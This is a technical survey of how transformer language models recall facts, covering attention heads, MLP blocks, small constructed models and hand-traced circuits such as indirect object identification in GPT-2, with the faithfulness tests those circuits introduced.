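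The model's final ranking also shows signs of misfiring. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", "football" comes first and "golf" third, but "quarterback", which isn't a sport, is fifth. After the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" is followed by "Albania" and then "Rome". The additive account predicts that other countries and other facts about the Colosseum will both rank highly. "Rome" is weaker evidence than "quarterback", because a head that correctly extracts "Italy" may also promote the closely related "Rome".

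A head's speciality need not match a human category. L21H9, a subject head for sports, promotes "tennis" for Roger Federer but "fight" for the Colosseum. Across 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, the tokens it promoted most strongly also included "beer", "guns" and "stocks".

### Components that supply the category

Relation heads promote many possible answers without favouring the right one. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the strongest relation head ranks "games" first, "soccer" sixth and "basketball" 31st. Chughtai and colleagues tested whether these heads depend on the subject by taking the outputs of the top five relation heads on one prompt and inserting them into another prompt with the same relation but a different subject. If the outputs carried information about the subject, the right answer should have lost support. Average performance did not fall for sports. For countries,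 the log probability of the right answer held up, but its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

This independence did not hold in Pythia-6.9B. L26H6 attends only to the relation, yet it promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Earlier heads have probably copied facts about the player to the position of "sport". When the experimenters blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, L26H6 promoted the same set of sports for every player. Attribution by source token therefore identifies the position a head reads from, but the vector at that position may already combine subject and relation.

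Mixed heads raise the same difficulty. For the Jordan prompt, L22H15 adds 0.397 to "basketball" and 0.354 to "football" from the subject's tokens. From the relation's tokens, it adds 1.082 to "games" and 1.026 to "basketball". The head's total is 1.427 for "basketball" and 1.354 for "games", so the addition happens within a single head. But the relation's contribution to "basketball" may itself include information about Jordan. When the experimenters blocked most of the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the right answer's rank in the relation's contribution worsened by an average of 167 places over 18 combinations of head and prompt. Almost all of this came from one combination, in which the answer already ranked below 22,000th. The other 17 worsened by an average of 9 places, and the median change over all 18 was 2 places.

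MLP blocks at the last position also promote answers of the requested kind. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", their summed output most strongly promotes "Niger", the beginning of "Burkina Faso", and "Georgia", and does not particularly promote "France". This could explain why Geva and colleagues found fewer extraction events in MLP blocks, since a block that promotes all countries will rarely rank the right one first. But for some relations, MLP blocks also have indirect effects that depend on the subject, and Chughtai and colleagues do not explain these.

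They estimate that MLP blocks contribute 30 per cent of the right answer's logit, mixed heads 27 per cent, relation heads 24 per cent and subject heads 18 per cent, excluding several components that lower that logit. They also ablated each group's direct path to the logits, so that later components could not compensate. The table gives the resulting increase in loss for five of the relations.

| Relation | Subject heads (%) | Relation heads (%) | Mixed heads (%) | MLP blocks (%) |
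|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17 | 254 | 346 | 483 |
| is in the country of | 250 | 710 | 375 | 207 |
| has the capital city of | 67 | 206 | 91 | 223 |
| plays in the league called the | 170 | 97 | 186 | 105 |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191 | 11 | 69 | 189 |

Every group of heads matters, but how much each contributes varies by relation. For sports, removing the subject heads harms the model's performance only slightly, presumably because mixed heads also extract the athlete's sport.

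The loss in this table penalises the model both for failing to name a sport and for naming the wrong one. A logit difference between "basketball" and "tennis" measures only the second kind of error, so it misses much of what relation heads and MLP blocks do. Chughtai and colleagues argue that earlier circuit studies left part of the behaviour unexplained because they relied on such differences.

Their definition of additivity requires several components that each promote the right answer, have meaningfully different effects on other tokens (so two identical heads would not count), and together favour the answer more reliably than any of them alone. They speculate that combining several shallow computations is easier for models than learning one longer one.

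### Extraction as a linear map

Both accounts require heads to turn the subject's vector into attributes, and the OV part of a head can do this only by a linear map. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear map can decode the attribute from the subject's enriched vector, but works well only for some relations. Heads could therefore extract the attribute for those relations. But a decoder built by researchers shows what information is available, and the model may extract it another way.

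A team at Google DeepMind found such a map in the weights of a single head. Their 2023 study used Pythia-2.8B and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For each athlete, the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. Each prompt began with an example about Tiger Woods and golf. The researchers replaced each component's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution for an athlete from another sport. This had a large effect for a few heads, which mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. These effects did not pass through later MLP blocks, so the heads' outputs already favoured the right sport. This is evidence against the possibility that the heads only carry over the athlete's identity and a later block extracts the sport.

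The most important head was L16H20, which is also one of the subject heads for sports in *Summing Up The Facts*. Multiplying its OV matrix by the output weights for the three sports gives a linear classifier built almost entirely from the model's own weights. This classifier was applied to the vector at the end of the athlete's name, in place of everything from layer 16 onwards, and was right for 98 per cent of the athletes. The full model was right for 100 per cent, but the way the athletes were selected guaranteed that score.

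One head can therefore almost solve the task, but the task doesn't require it to select among attributes. The correct answer is always a sport and the classifier can return only three answers, so the head never has to score "basketball" above "NBA" or "Chicago". The researchers suspect that the golf example raises the scores of all sports. Without it, the model gave considerable weight to "his" and "her". The example may therefore have the effect that the additive account attributes to relation heads and MLP blocks.

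L16H20 also acts through the next five most important heads, which get much of their effect from what it writes at the end of the athlete's name. Some of the extraction therefore happens before anything reaches the last position. This early extraction hardly depends on the rest of the prompt, since the classifier worked nearly as well on vectors from prompts that contained only the name.

The same team also tried to find out how MLP neurons put the sport there. For two-token names, the MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 were enough to identify the sport with 86 per cent accuracy. These blocks have to associate "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" with basketball, but not "Michael Duncan". The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a combination of first name and surname and then write every known fact about that person.

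To test whether single neurons combine the two names, Google DeepMind compared average activations across four groups of athletes:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither name)

A neuron that only adds the two names' contributions has an excess of zero, while one that responds only to their combination has a positive excess. Among neurons that directly affected L16H20, the neuron's own non-linearity typically accounted for only about 23 per cent of the excess, and most of the combining had already happened in earlier blocks. The researchers also ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Jordan. A neuron's effect on one fact barely correlated with its effect on another, except for two facts whose answers were both years. Different neurons therefore seem to supply different facts, even though all the facts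 end up at the same position.

The team found evidence against the idea that early blocks only scramble each name into an almost random code, which later blocks then look up. Pure scrambling would not explain why a trained classifier could read the sport increasingly well from one layer to the next, or why known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones even in early blocks. The researchers also found a neuron in layer 5 that responded more to baseball players. Its activation was higher for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89 per cent of the time, and ablating it raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It worked partly through L16H20, but it also responded to apparently unrelated text, such as "External Links" on Wikipedia. In their post, the researchers say that their wider attempt to reverse-engineer the look-up "mostly failed", and the computation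 that prepares the input for the linear extraction is still much harder to understand than the extraction itself.

### What a head's output carries

The vocabulary projection describes an activation only through the tokens it promotes. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, instead look for all the inputs that would produce almost the same activation:

B = { x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

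Here z is the activation under study, f(x) is the corresponding activation for input x, D is a distance measure and ε is a threshold. A separately trained network generates candidate inputs, and the experimenters run each one through the original model to check how far its activation is from z. The features shared by the inputs in B show what z encodes. In a small model trained to count letters, the vector at the target letter encoded both the letter and its count. After an attention head had copied from that vector to the answer position, inputs with different letters but the same count produced nearly the same activation there.

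The method could test whether a head transmits the owner or the company's identity in the prompt "Beats Music is owned by". If the head transmits only the owner, other companies owned by Apple should produce nearly the same output. If the relation has no influence on the head, changing the relation in the prompt should also leave the output nearly the same. The answer would depend on ε, which researchers choose. Huang and colleagues present their results on factual recall as preliminary.

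Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, examined whether head outputs reveal the relation. They trained linear classifiers on four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five examples for each of five relations. The classifiers identified the relation from the heads' separate contributions just before the answer with 90 to 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the researchers kept only what each head had read from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65 per cent.

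Most of the relation can thus be recovered from what the heads read from the subject, but other positions add a good deal. The additive account predicts such an addition from relation heads. The 65 per cent shows that contributions from the subject differ between relations, which may reflect selection but has other possible explanations. Some relations apply only to certain kinds of subject, so the subject's type can reveal the relation. The prompts also showed the model the whole sentence with blanks before it filled them in, so the subject's vector could already contain information about the relation. Popovič and Färber also stress that their attribution scores explain the classifier's decisions, not the model's own computation.

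### Promoting the fact or suppressing its rival

A head can also help the model produce the right answer by lowering the score of a competing answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Competition of Mechanisms*, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small scored the false answer from the prompt above the true one in 96 per cent of 10,000 cases.

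Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70 per cent of the contributions that shifted the balance towards the true answer. They attended mainly to "Google" and lowered the false answer's logit by an average of 1.13 and 1.05 respectively, but did little to raise the true answer's logit. Adding 1 to the logit of "Apple" widens its margin over "Google" by the same amount as subtracting 1 from the logit of "Google", so these heads would look like recall heads from the margin alone. Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five instead raised that share to about half. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30 per cent to about half.

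Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether such heads suppress only false statements. They replaced the false answer in the prompt with the true one, so that the model only had to repeat it. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should hardly have lowered the share of true answers, but that share fell steadily. At ten times the original attention, both models gave the true answer less than 70 per cent of the time. The heads evidently suppress copying from the prompt, whether or not the copied statement is true.

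In Pythia-6.9B, a head's effect also depended on the kind of answer. L24H5 favoured the true answer in some categories and the false one in others, so its average contribution was close to zero and a search over the whole dataset could easily miss it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B, where support for the true answer was spread over several heads. It also reports that strengthening the original heads was ineffective for subject areas with few examples in the dataset.

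The original experiment was supposed to include only facts that the model could already complete correctly. Dotsinski and colleagues found that without the false statement, the true answer was GPT-2's top prediction in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. They reproduced the main findings after correcting this. Even so, in nearly half of the original GPT-2 prompts, a true answer after the intervention differed from the model's top prediction without the false statement.

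Campregher and colleagues also found that in 62 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, so the model could copy it without recalling a fact. When attention to the false answer was multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71 per cent of these prompts but in only 23 per cent of the others. In 45 per cent of the others, it gave neither the true nor the false answer. Suppressing "Google" lets another answer rank first, but the model outputs "Apple" only if other components have promoted it.

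## Small and constructed models: what attention and MLP blocks are each able to do

Attention heads and MLP blocks both contribute to recall in trained language models, and their relative contributions vary between relations and between models, so it is hard to tell what either component could do alone. Theorists therefore choose the weights of a small transformer by hand and prove that it answers correctly for every fact in an idealised dataset. Such a construction proves that the architecture can do the task, but it doesn't show whether training would produce those weights, or whether a trained model that answers equally well works in the same way.

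### Facts in a weight matrix

The simplest construction is an associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors in the way that ROME assumes. If e_x is the vector of subject x and u_f(x) is the vector of its attribute, the matrix is

W = Σ_x u_f(x) e_xᵀ

Multiplying W by e_x gives u_f(x), plus interference from every other fact whose input vector overlaps with e_x. Orthogonal vectors don't overlap, but only d of them fit in d dimensions. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, use random vectors, which overlap slightly, and accept the interference as long as the right attribute still scores highest. They prove that the matrix can then hold d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, if no two subjects share an attribute. An MLP block with m neurons can hold close to m × d facts. Both kinds of memory showed the same scaling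 when the researchers trained them.

The OV part of an attention head can store facts in the same way. In a second task, a one-layer transformer must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and produce the attribute. Nichani and colleagues prove that the model can reach perfect accuracy if it has roughly as many attention weights, or roughly as many MLP weights, as there are facts, so either component can make up for a lack of storage in the other.

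*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for an MLP block that stores F facts using a number of parameters roughly proportional to F log F, the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. For the same number of facts, the construction by Nichani's group needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best variant in *MLPs are Hebbians*. Garcia, Liu and colleagues also found that a block that only slightly prefers the right attribute on clean input fails when attention supplies the input, because the subject's vector then arrives mixed with traces of other tokens. When they inserted trained fact-storing blocks into a frozen attention-only model, its accuracy lagged until the right attribute led the next-best one by a clear margin.

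In these models, attention carries over the subject's identity and the MLP block turns it into the attribute. This shows that the work can be divided this way, but the task has no relations, so the MLP block never has to select among several attributes of one subject.

A transformer with such a block might still ignore it and memorise the facts in its attention weights. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called fact-adaptive accuracy to detect this. The paper's transformers did use the block under restrictions that included removing the residual connections and fixing the value and output matrices of attention to the identity.

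### Selection by an MLP block or by heads

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, consider N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different attribute, and all relations draw on the same pool of N attributes. The facts are in the subject embeddings, which consist of one block for each relation:

x = (v_1, v_2, …, v_R, 0)

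v_r is a code for the subject's attribute under relation r. It has 6 log₂ N entries, each +1 or −1, enough to keep N codes distinguishable. The embedding corresponds to the enriched vector at "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by", and the model only has to select the right block.

In one construction, an MLP block does the selecting. The embedding of relation j is zero except for its last entry, which is the number j. Attention is uniform, so it averages the subject and the relation, and the value matrix doubles the result. The MLP block receives (v_1, …, v_R, j) and computes for every r

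[v_r − 2|j − r|]₊ − [−v_r − 2|j − r|]₊

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. If r equals j, the penalty 2|j − r| is zero and the expression equals v_r. Otherwise the penalty is at least 2, which exceeds every entry of v_r, and both terms vanish. The sum over all r is therefore v_j, the attribute the prompt asks for. This requires an embedding of 6R log₂ N + 1 numbers.

The other construction has no MLP block and uses one head per relation. The OV part of head r copies only block r, so the selected attribute depends on which head attends to the subject. Each relation has its own code of 6 log₂ R entries, which brings the embedding size to 6R log₂ N + 6 log₂ R + 1. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the embedding has 1,177 entries, compared with 1,153 in the MLP version.

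Head r compares the code of the relation in the prompt with its own. If they match, the subject gets a higher attention score than the relation token, and if they don't, the relation token gets the higher score. With only two tokens, the softmax gives the subject the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−g))

where g is the subject's score minus the relation token's. A gap of 1 gives a weight of 0.731, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. At −5 the weight is 0.007, and the head writes almost nothing, because the relation token contains no attribute. With 16 heads and gaps of at least 5 in the right direction, the matching head writes at least 0.993 of its code, while the weights of the other 15 add up to about 0.1 at most. Multiplying all scores by a larger constant brings attention as close to a perfect switch as desired.

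This is a pure case of the selection account, because the relation affects only where the heads attend. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a slower version with two heads per layer and 1 + log₂ R layers, or five layers for 16 relations. The first layer copies all the subject's attributes to the relation's position, and each later layer removes half of the remaining attributes by adding their negatives. A head that promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks for a country therefore does not rule out selection, because later heads may remove what it wrote.

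### What the trained models did

To test whether training leads to such solutions, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. They used a single head with attention fixed to be uniform, so only the MLP block could select. They report similar results with learned attention, but a single head can't select between blocks the way 16 heads can, so these experiments don't show whether training leads to selection by an MLP block rather than by heads when both are available.

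With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for the models to memorise every fact, whatever the number of relations. That is about a ninth of what the construction needs for 16 relations. With fixed random embeddings, 16 relations required 512 dimensions. The learned embeddings had roughly the predicted structure. For each relation, a linear map could recover the attribute from the subject's embedding, even for subjects not used to fit the map.

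To test whether the MLP block had learned to select or had memorised the facts, Ravfogel and colleagues froze it, invented new facts, and used the fitted maps to calculate subject embeddings that encoded them. The model recalled a substantial share of the new facts without further training, which would have been impossible if the block had stored the old facts. When they changed one attribute in a subject's vector, the answer for that relation usually changed to match and the answers for other relations stayed the same.

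Models with too few dimensions often gave an attribute of the right subject under the wrong relation. At 48 dimensions and 16 relations, accuracy was 59 per cent, and 84 per cent of the errors were of this kind, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. Models with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy made this error in 39 per cent of cases. Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors to language models confusing one capital city with another, but that mistake has the right relation and the wrong subject. Confusion with a similar subject accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the errors at 48 dimensions.

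The evidence from pretrained language models is only correlational. Across five models, linear maps from the subject's vector to the first token of the attribute achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 at the best layer for facts about people, compared with 0.44 for the input embeddings. A score of 1 would mean that the right token always ranked first. The difference fits the idea of subject enrichment, but it doesn't identify the component that selects the attribute.

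### Two heads that add up to the answer

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, constructed a one-layer model without MLP blocks that follows a different plan. A relation head attends to the relation and adds 1 to the logit of every attribute of the requested type. A subject head attends to the subject and subtracts 1 from every attribute that doesn't belong to it. If the prompt asks for the country of the Parthenon, the contributions are:

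| Token | Relation head | Subject head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The year the Parthenon was built | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The year the Colosseum was built | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Neither head's attention depends on what the other reads, and only the sum of their outputs determines the answer. This resembles the additive account of subject and relation heads in Pythia-2.8B, but here the subject head suppresses wrong answers instead of promoting right ones, so the mechanism does not meet Chughtai and colleagues' strict definition of additivity. Because the subject head adds nothing to the logit of "Greece", ranking heads by their contribution to the right answer would miss it, even though the logit difference between "Greece" and "Italy" depends entirely on it.

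When Vasudeva and colleagues trained a three-head model of this kind, one head closely matched the constructed relation head and another matched the subject head. Other random seeds can produce a subject head that promotes the subject's own attributes, as in the construction by Nichani and colleagues. With 2,048 subjects instead of 256, the heads matched the construction poorly, although recall was still perfect. The same architecture, trained on the same kind of data, can therefore learn different mechanisms that are equally accurate.

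A purely additive mechanism can also fail when two relations share attributes. Suppose Ana was born in Paris and works in London, while Ben was born in London and works in Paris. Changing the question from birthplace to workplace must shift the balance towards London for Ana and towards Paris for Ben. But if the relation's contribution doesn't depend on the subject, the change shifts the balance by the same amount for both, so the model can't answer all four questions correctly. Vasudeva's construction avoids this problem because no attribute can answer two different relations. Ravfogel's task does have shared attributes, and both of its constructions handle them by using the relation to select among the subject's attributes. Additive recall may therefore work well for sports and countries, which hardly overlap, but a model that knows both birthplaces and workplaces needs a mechanism that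 isn't purely additive.

### Fine-tuning attention to use stored facts

Vasudeva and colleagues also studied prompts that never name the relation, such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,". A two-layer model that had learned 8 attributes for each of 256 subjects had near-zero accuracy on such prompts. After fine-tuning on half the subjects, it could also answer for the other half. In the attention-only construction, the subject head can keep its OV part, which stores the facts, while the relation head learns to infer the type from the attributes already in the prompt. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one or two gradient steps on each of the relevant matrices are enough to make this change.

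In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) store the facts in a frozen MLP block and fine-tune only the attention. Given any two of a fact's subject, relation and answer, the MLP block returns the third. The model uses the block twice, first to infer the relation from two subject-answer pairs, and then to get the answer for a new subject from that relation.

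If attention gives both example pairs the same weight, the MLP block can't distinguish the right relation from one that swaps the two answers. The logit gap between these relations is proportional to

(v_1 − v_3)(v_2 − v_4)

where v_1 and v_2 are the weights on the first subject and its answer, and v_3 and v_4 are those on the second pair. Equal weights make the gap zero, while weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 make it proportional to 0.09. Fine-tuning did produce this pattern of equal weights within a pair and unequal weights between pairs, including when the researchers had trained the MLP block instead of constructing it. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. However, the training data supplied the relation as an intermediate answer, and Huang and colleagues prove that without this step their restricted model can't exceed an accuracy of one third.

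### When facts become readable in looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained such models with an 11-layer block and either 4 or 8 loops on invented biographies. Each biography contained five attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. After every loop, the researchers used a tuned lens, which adds a trained linear map to the logit lens, to predict the attribute from the vector at the position before it. They measured the improvement over guessing in bits:

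M(t) = log₂ K − CE(t)

K is the number of possible values, and CE(t) is the prediction loss after loop t. They fitted the lens on some of the people in the training data and tested it on others. The table gives the average number of loops M took to reach 95% of its final value.

| People in the training data | Model with 4 loops | Model with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.99 | 3.86 |
| 50,000 | 2.98 | 5.53 |
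| 100,000 | 3.77 | 6.73 |

All models ended at about 8.93 bits, so increasing the number of facts delayed recall without making it less accurate. Ordinary transformers of the same width and total depth, with separate weights for every layer, reached half of their final value after 81 to 88 per cent of their layers. The looped models did so after 23 to 65 per cent.

These models had to give the right answer only after the last loop. Massoli and colleagues also trained eight configurations to answer after every loop, with a separate normalisation before each output. All eight were within 0.02 bits of their final value after the first loop, so the delay came from the training method rather than a need for repeated computation.

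The same researchers tested whether a model uses the facts it retrieves along the way. They used a six-loop model that answers chains of ten relations, where each answer is the subject of the next question. They replaced the part of one vector that identified the current entity with the corresponding part from another chain. The model then gave the other chain's answer in 79 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the loop. Random replacements of the same size had this effect in 51 per cent of cases at the first loop, but were 67.5 to 81.6 percentage points less effective than the targeted ones at later loops. When the other chain had reached the same entity through different relations, the replacement left the original answer unchanged in more than 99.5 per cent of cases.

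Massoli and colleagues measured recall after whole blocks of layers, so they can't tell whether attention or an MLP block extracted the attribute. The constructions show that either can do it, and the looped models show that the training method can change how early extraction happens. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine how a model divides this work, and researchers have to test each model to find out.

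## Circuits traced by hand and the tests they introduced

According to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the most studied circuit in language models is one that copies a name from the prompt rather than recalling a fact. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it by hand in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Its heads, like those that extract attributes, have to favour one of several candidates, and researchers know in unusual detail how they do so.

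The task is indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured performance by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 prompts this difference averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of cases. The corrupted prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name is repeated and neither of the first two is the obvious answer.

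### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component at once, so it can't show which of them used it. Path patching changes the output for chosen receivers only. To measure how a head h affects a receiver r, Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

1. They run the corrupted prompt and store all activations.
2. They do the same with the original prompt.
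3. They run the original prompt again with h at its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its original value. MLP blocks respond to the change as usual. They record what r would have received.
4. They run the original prompt once more, give r the recorded input, and let everything after r respond.

The drop in the logit difference measures the importance of the path from h to r. The receiver r can be the final vector, or just the query, key or value input of another head. The search starts at the output and finds the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those.

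Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. A network with two layers f₀ and f₁ computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, in which the input x occurs four times, once for each path to the output:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

An explanation claims that only some of the paths from the input x to the output matter. To test it, the experimenter gives each path its own copy of x, then feeds the original prompt into the copies on the paths claimed to matter and another prompt into the rest. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same.

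Induction heads continue repeated sequences. After "A B … A", they attend to "B" and make it more likely as the next token. The standard explanation is that an earlier head has marked "B" as the token that follows "A". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this explanation in a two-layer model and found that its paths accounted for only 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, most of which carry information about the current token, raised this to 48.6 per cent.

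### Seven classes of heads

The circuit for indirect objects contains 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues sorted into seven classes. The table describes the classes for the prompt about Mary and John.

| Class (number of heads) | Position where it acts | Attends mainly to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2) | The token after the first "John" | The first "John" | That "John" came just before |
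| Duplicate-token (3) | The second "John" | The first "John" | Where the first "John" is |
| Induction (4) | The second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Where the first "John" is, and that the name is repeated |
| S-inhibition (4) | The last position | The second "John" | A signal that steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover (3) | The last position | "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" |
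| Negative name mover (2) | The last position | "Mary" | A lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover (8) | The last position | Names, in varying patterns | Little, until the name movers are ablated |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. They give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its score. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors of names after the first MLP block by each head's OV matrix and read off the logits. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

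The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) affect the name movers' queries. Replacing their output on this path made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Their signal has two parts, the name itself and the position where it first occurred, which the experimenters separated by inserting outputs from prompts with different names or with the first two names swapped. The resulting logit difference was roughly

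2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is right, unrelated or reversed. Reversing the position alone brought the difference down to −0.99, so that the model preferred "John". The heads thus work largely with a pointer to a place in the text, and would do much the same for any other name there.

The earlier heads are less fully explained. Altering the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88 per cent of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the names had less than 8 per cent of that effect. But Wang and colleagues did not work out how induction heads, which normally promote the next token of a sequence, produce this position signal.

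The two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, are the same heads that Ortu's group later found suppressing "Google" in the prompts about the iPhone.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they ablated all three known ones at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to promote "Mary", and the negative heads had become less negative. Of the eight heads classed as backups, four normally behave much like weak name movers, while others attend equally to both names or mainly to "John". The researchers suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

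The task can be done with fewer parts. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports perfect accuracy from a single-layer model with two heads and no MLP block, trained only on this task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when every head outside C is replaced by its average output on the corrupted prompts. Faithfulness requires a small gap

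|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap between the circuit and the full model was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's 3.56. It used 1.1 per cent of the combinations of head and token position, but kept every MLP block. Ablating all MLP blocks after the first reversed the model's preference, to −1.1, so the heads can't do the task alone. Miller and colleagues point out that the circuit specifies connections between heads, whereas this test ablates whole heads, and that the test's score is sensitive to such choices.

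A faithful circuit can still omit parts that the model uses. If two routes each suffice for the answer, a circuit with only one of them scores perfectly. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K means C without K. Suppose C contains the name movers but no backups, and K is the set of name movers. The model then loses only 5 per cent of its logit difference, while the circuit has hardly anything left to promote "Mary".

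With 26 heads, there are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search that built K one head at a time to maximize the difference found values as high as 3.09, almost the model's entire score. The sets it found mixed several classes, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing. The circuit therefore fails the completeness test in its strict form.

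Minimality requires each head v in the circuit to make a difference at least once some other set K is gone. For every v there must be a K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. With all four S-inhibition heads ablated, for example, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring L8H10 raised it to 1.01. Every head passed a threshold of 1 per cent of the model's score, though some only just. Restoring one backup head moved the difference from 0.41 to 0.45, and only after the experimenters had ablated all the name movers and negative heads. The criterion is lenient in this respect, because the researcher may choose a different K for each head. A head can pass without doing anything noticeable in the intact model.

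A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, shows that a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads revealed that it was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the targeted search.

The explanation also predicts that repeating "Mary" should confuse the model, since the model is supposed to find the answer by discarding repeated names. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred "John" from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4 per cent. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting duplicates, although Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found such prompts without the circuit, and that S-inhibition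 heads behave on them in ways their analysis does not cover.

### How the model knows that a name is due

All three criteria use F, which compares only two names, so anything that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally cancels out. The full model gives "Mary" a probability of 49 per cent on average, but the circuit's average difference of 3.10 would be the same if it gave "Mary" 1 per cent and "John" 0.045 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues therefore object that the study explains how the model selects between the names, but not how it comes to predict a name at all. They consider the narrower question legitimate as long as researchers say what it leaves out.

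Measuring the probability of "Mary" would only partly solve the problem. The corrupted prompts also call for a name, so a head's average output on them still carries the information that a name comes next, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Components outside the circuit can therefore keep promoting names even while they are ablated. Finding them would require corrupted prompts that call for some other kind of word.

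### Years and function arguments

Two later circuits also became reference cases. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should exceed 32. They measured the total probability of valid two-digit years minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7 per cent. For the corrupted prompts, they changed the first year's last two digits to 01.

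Their circuit consists of seven heads and the last four MLP blocks. When everything else received the corrupted prompt, the circuit scored 72.7 per cent, or 89.5 per cent of the original score by their calculation. When they corrupted the circuit instead and left the rest intact, the score fell to −36.6 per cent. The heads attend to the "32" and promote "32" itself, which is a wrong answer, and the MLP blocks in layers 9 and 10 then promote the years above it. The ten most important neurons in layer 10 together roughly do this, though no single neuron there does. The model also uses this circuit when the prompt gives the end year and asks for the start, and it wrongly predicts a later year.

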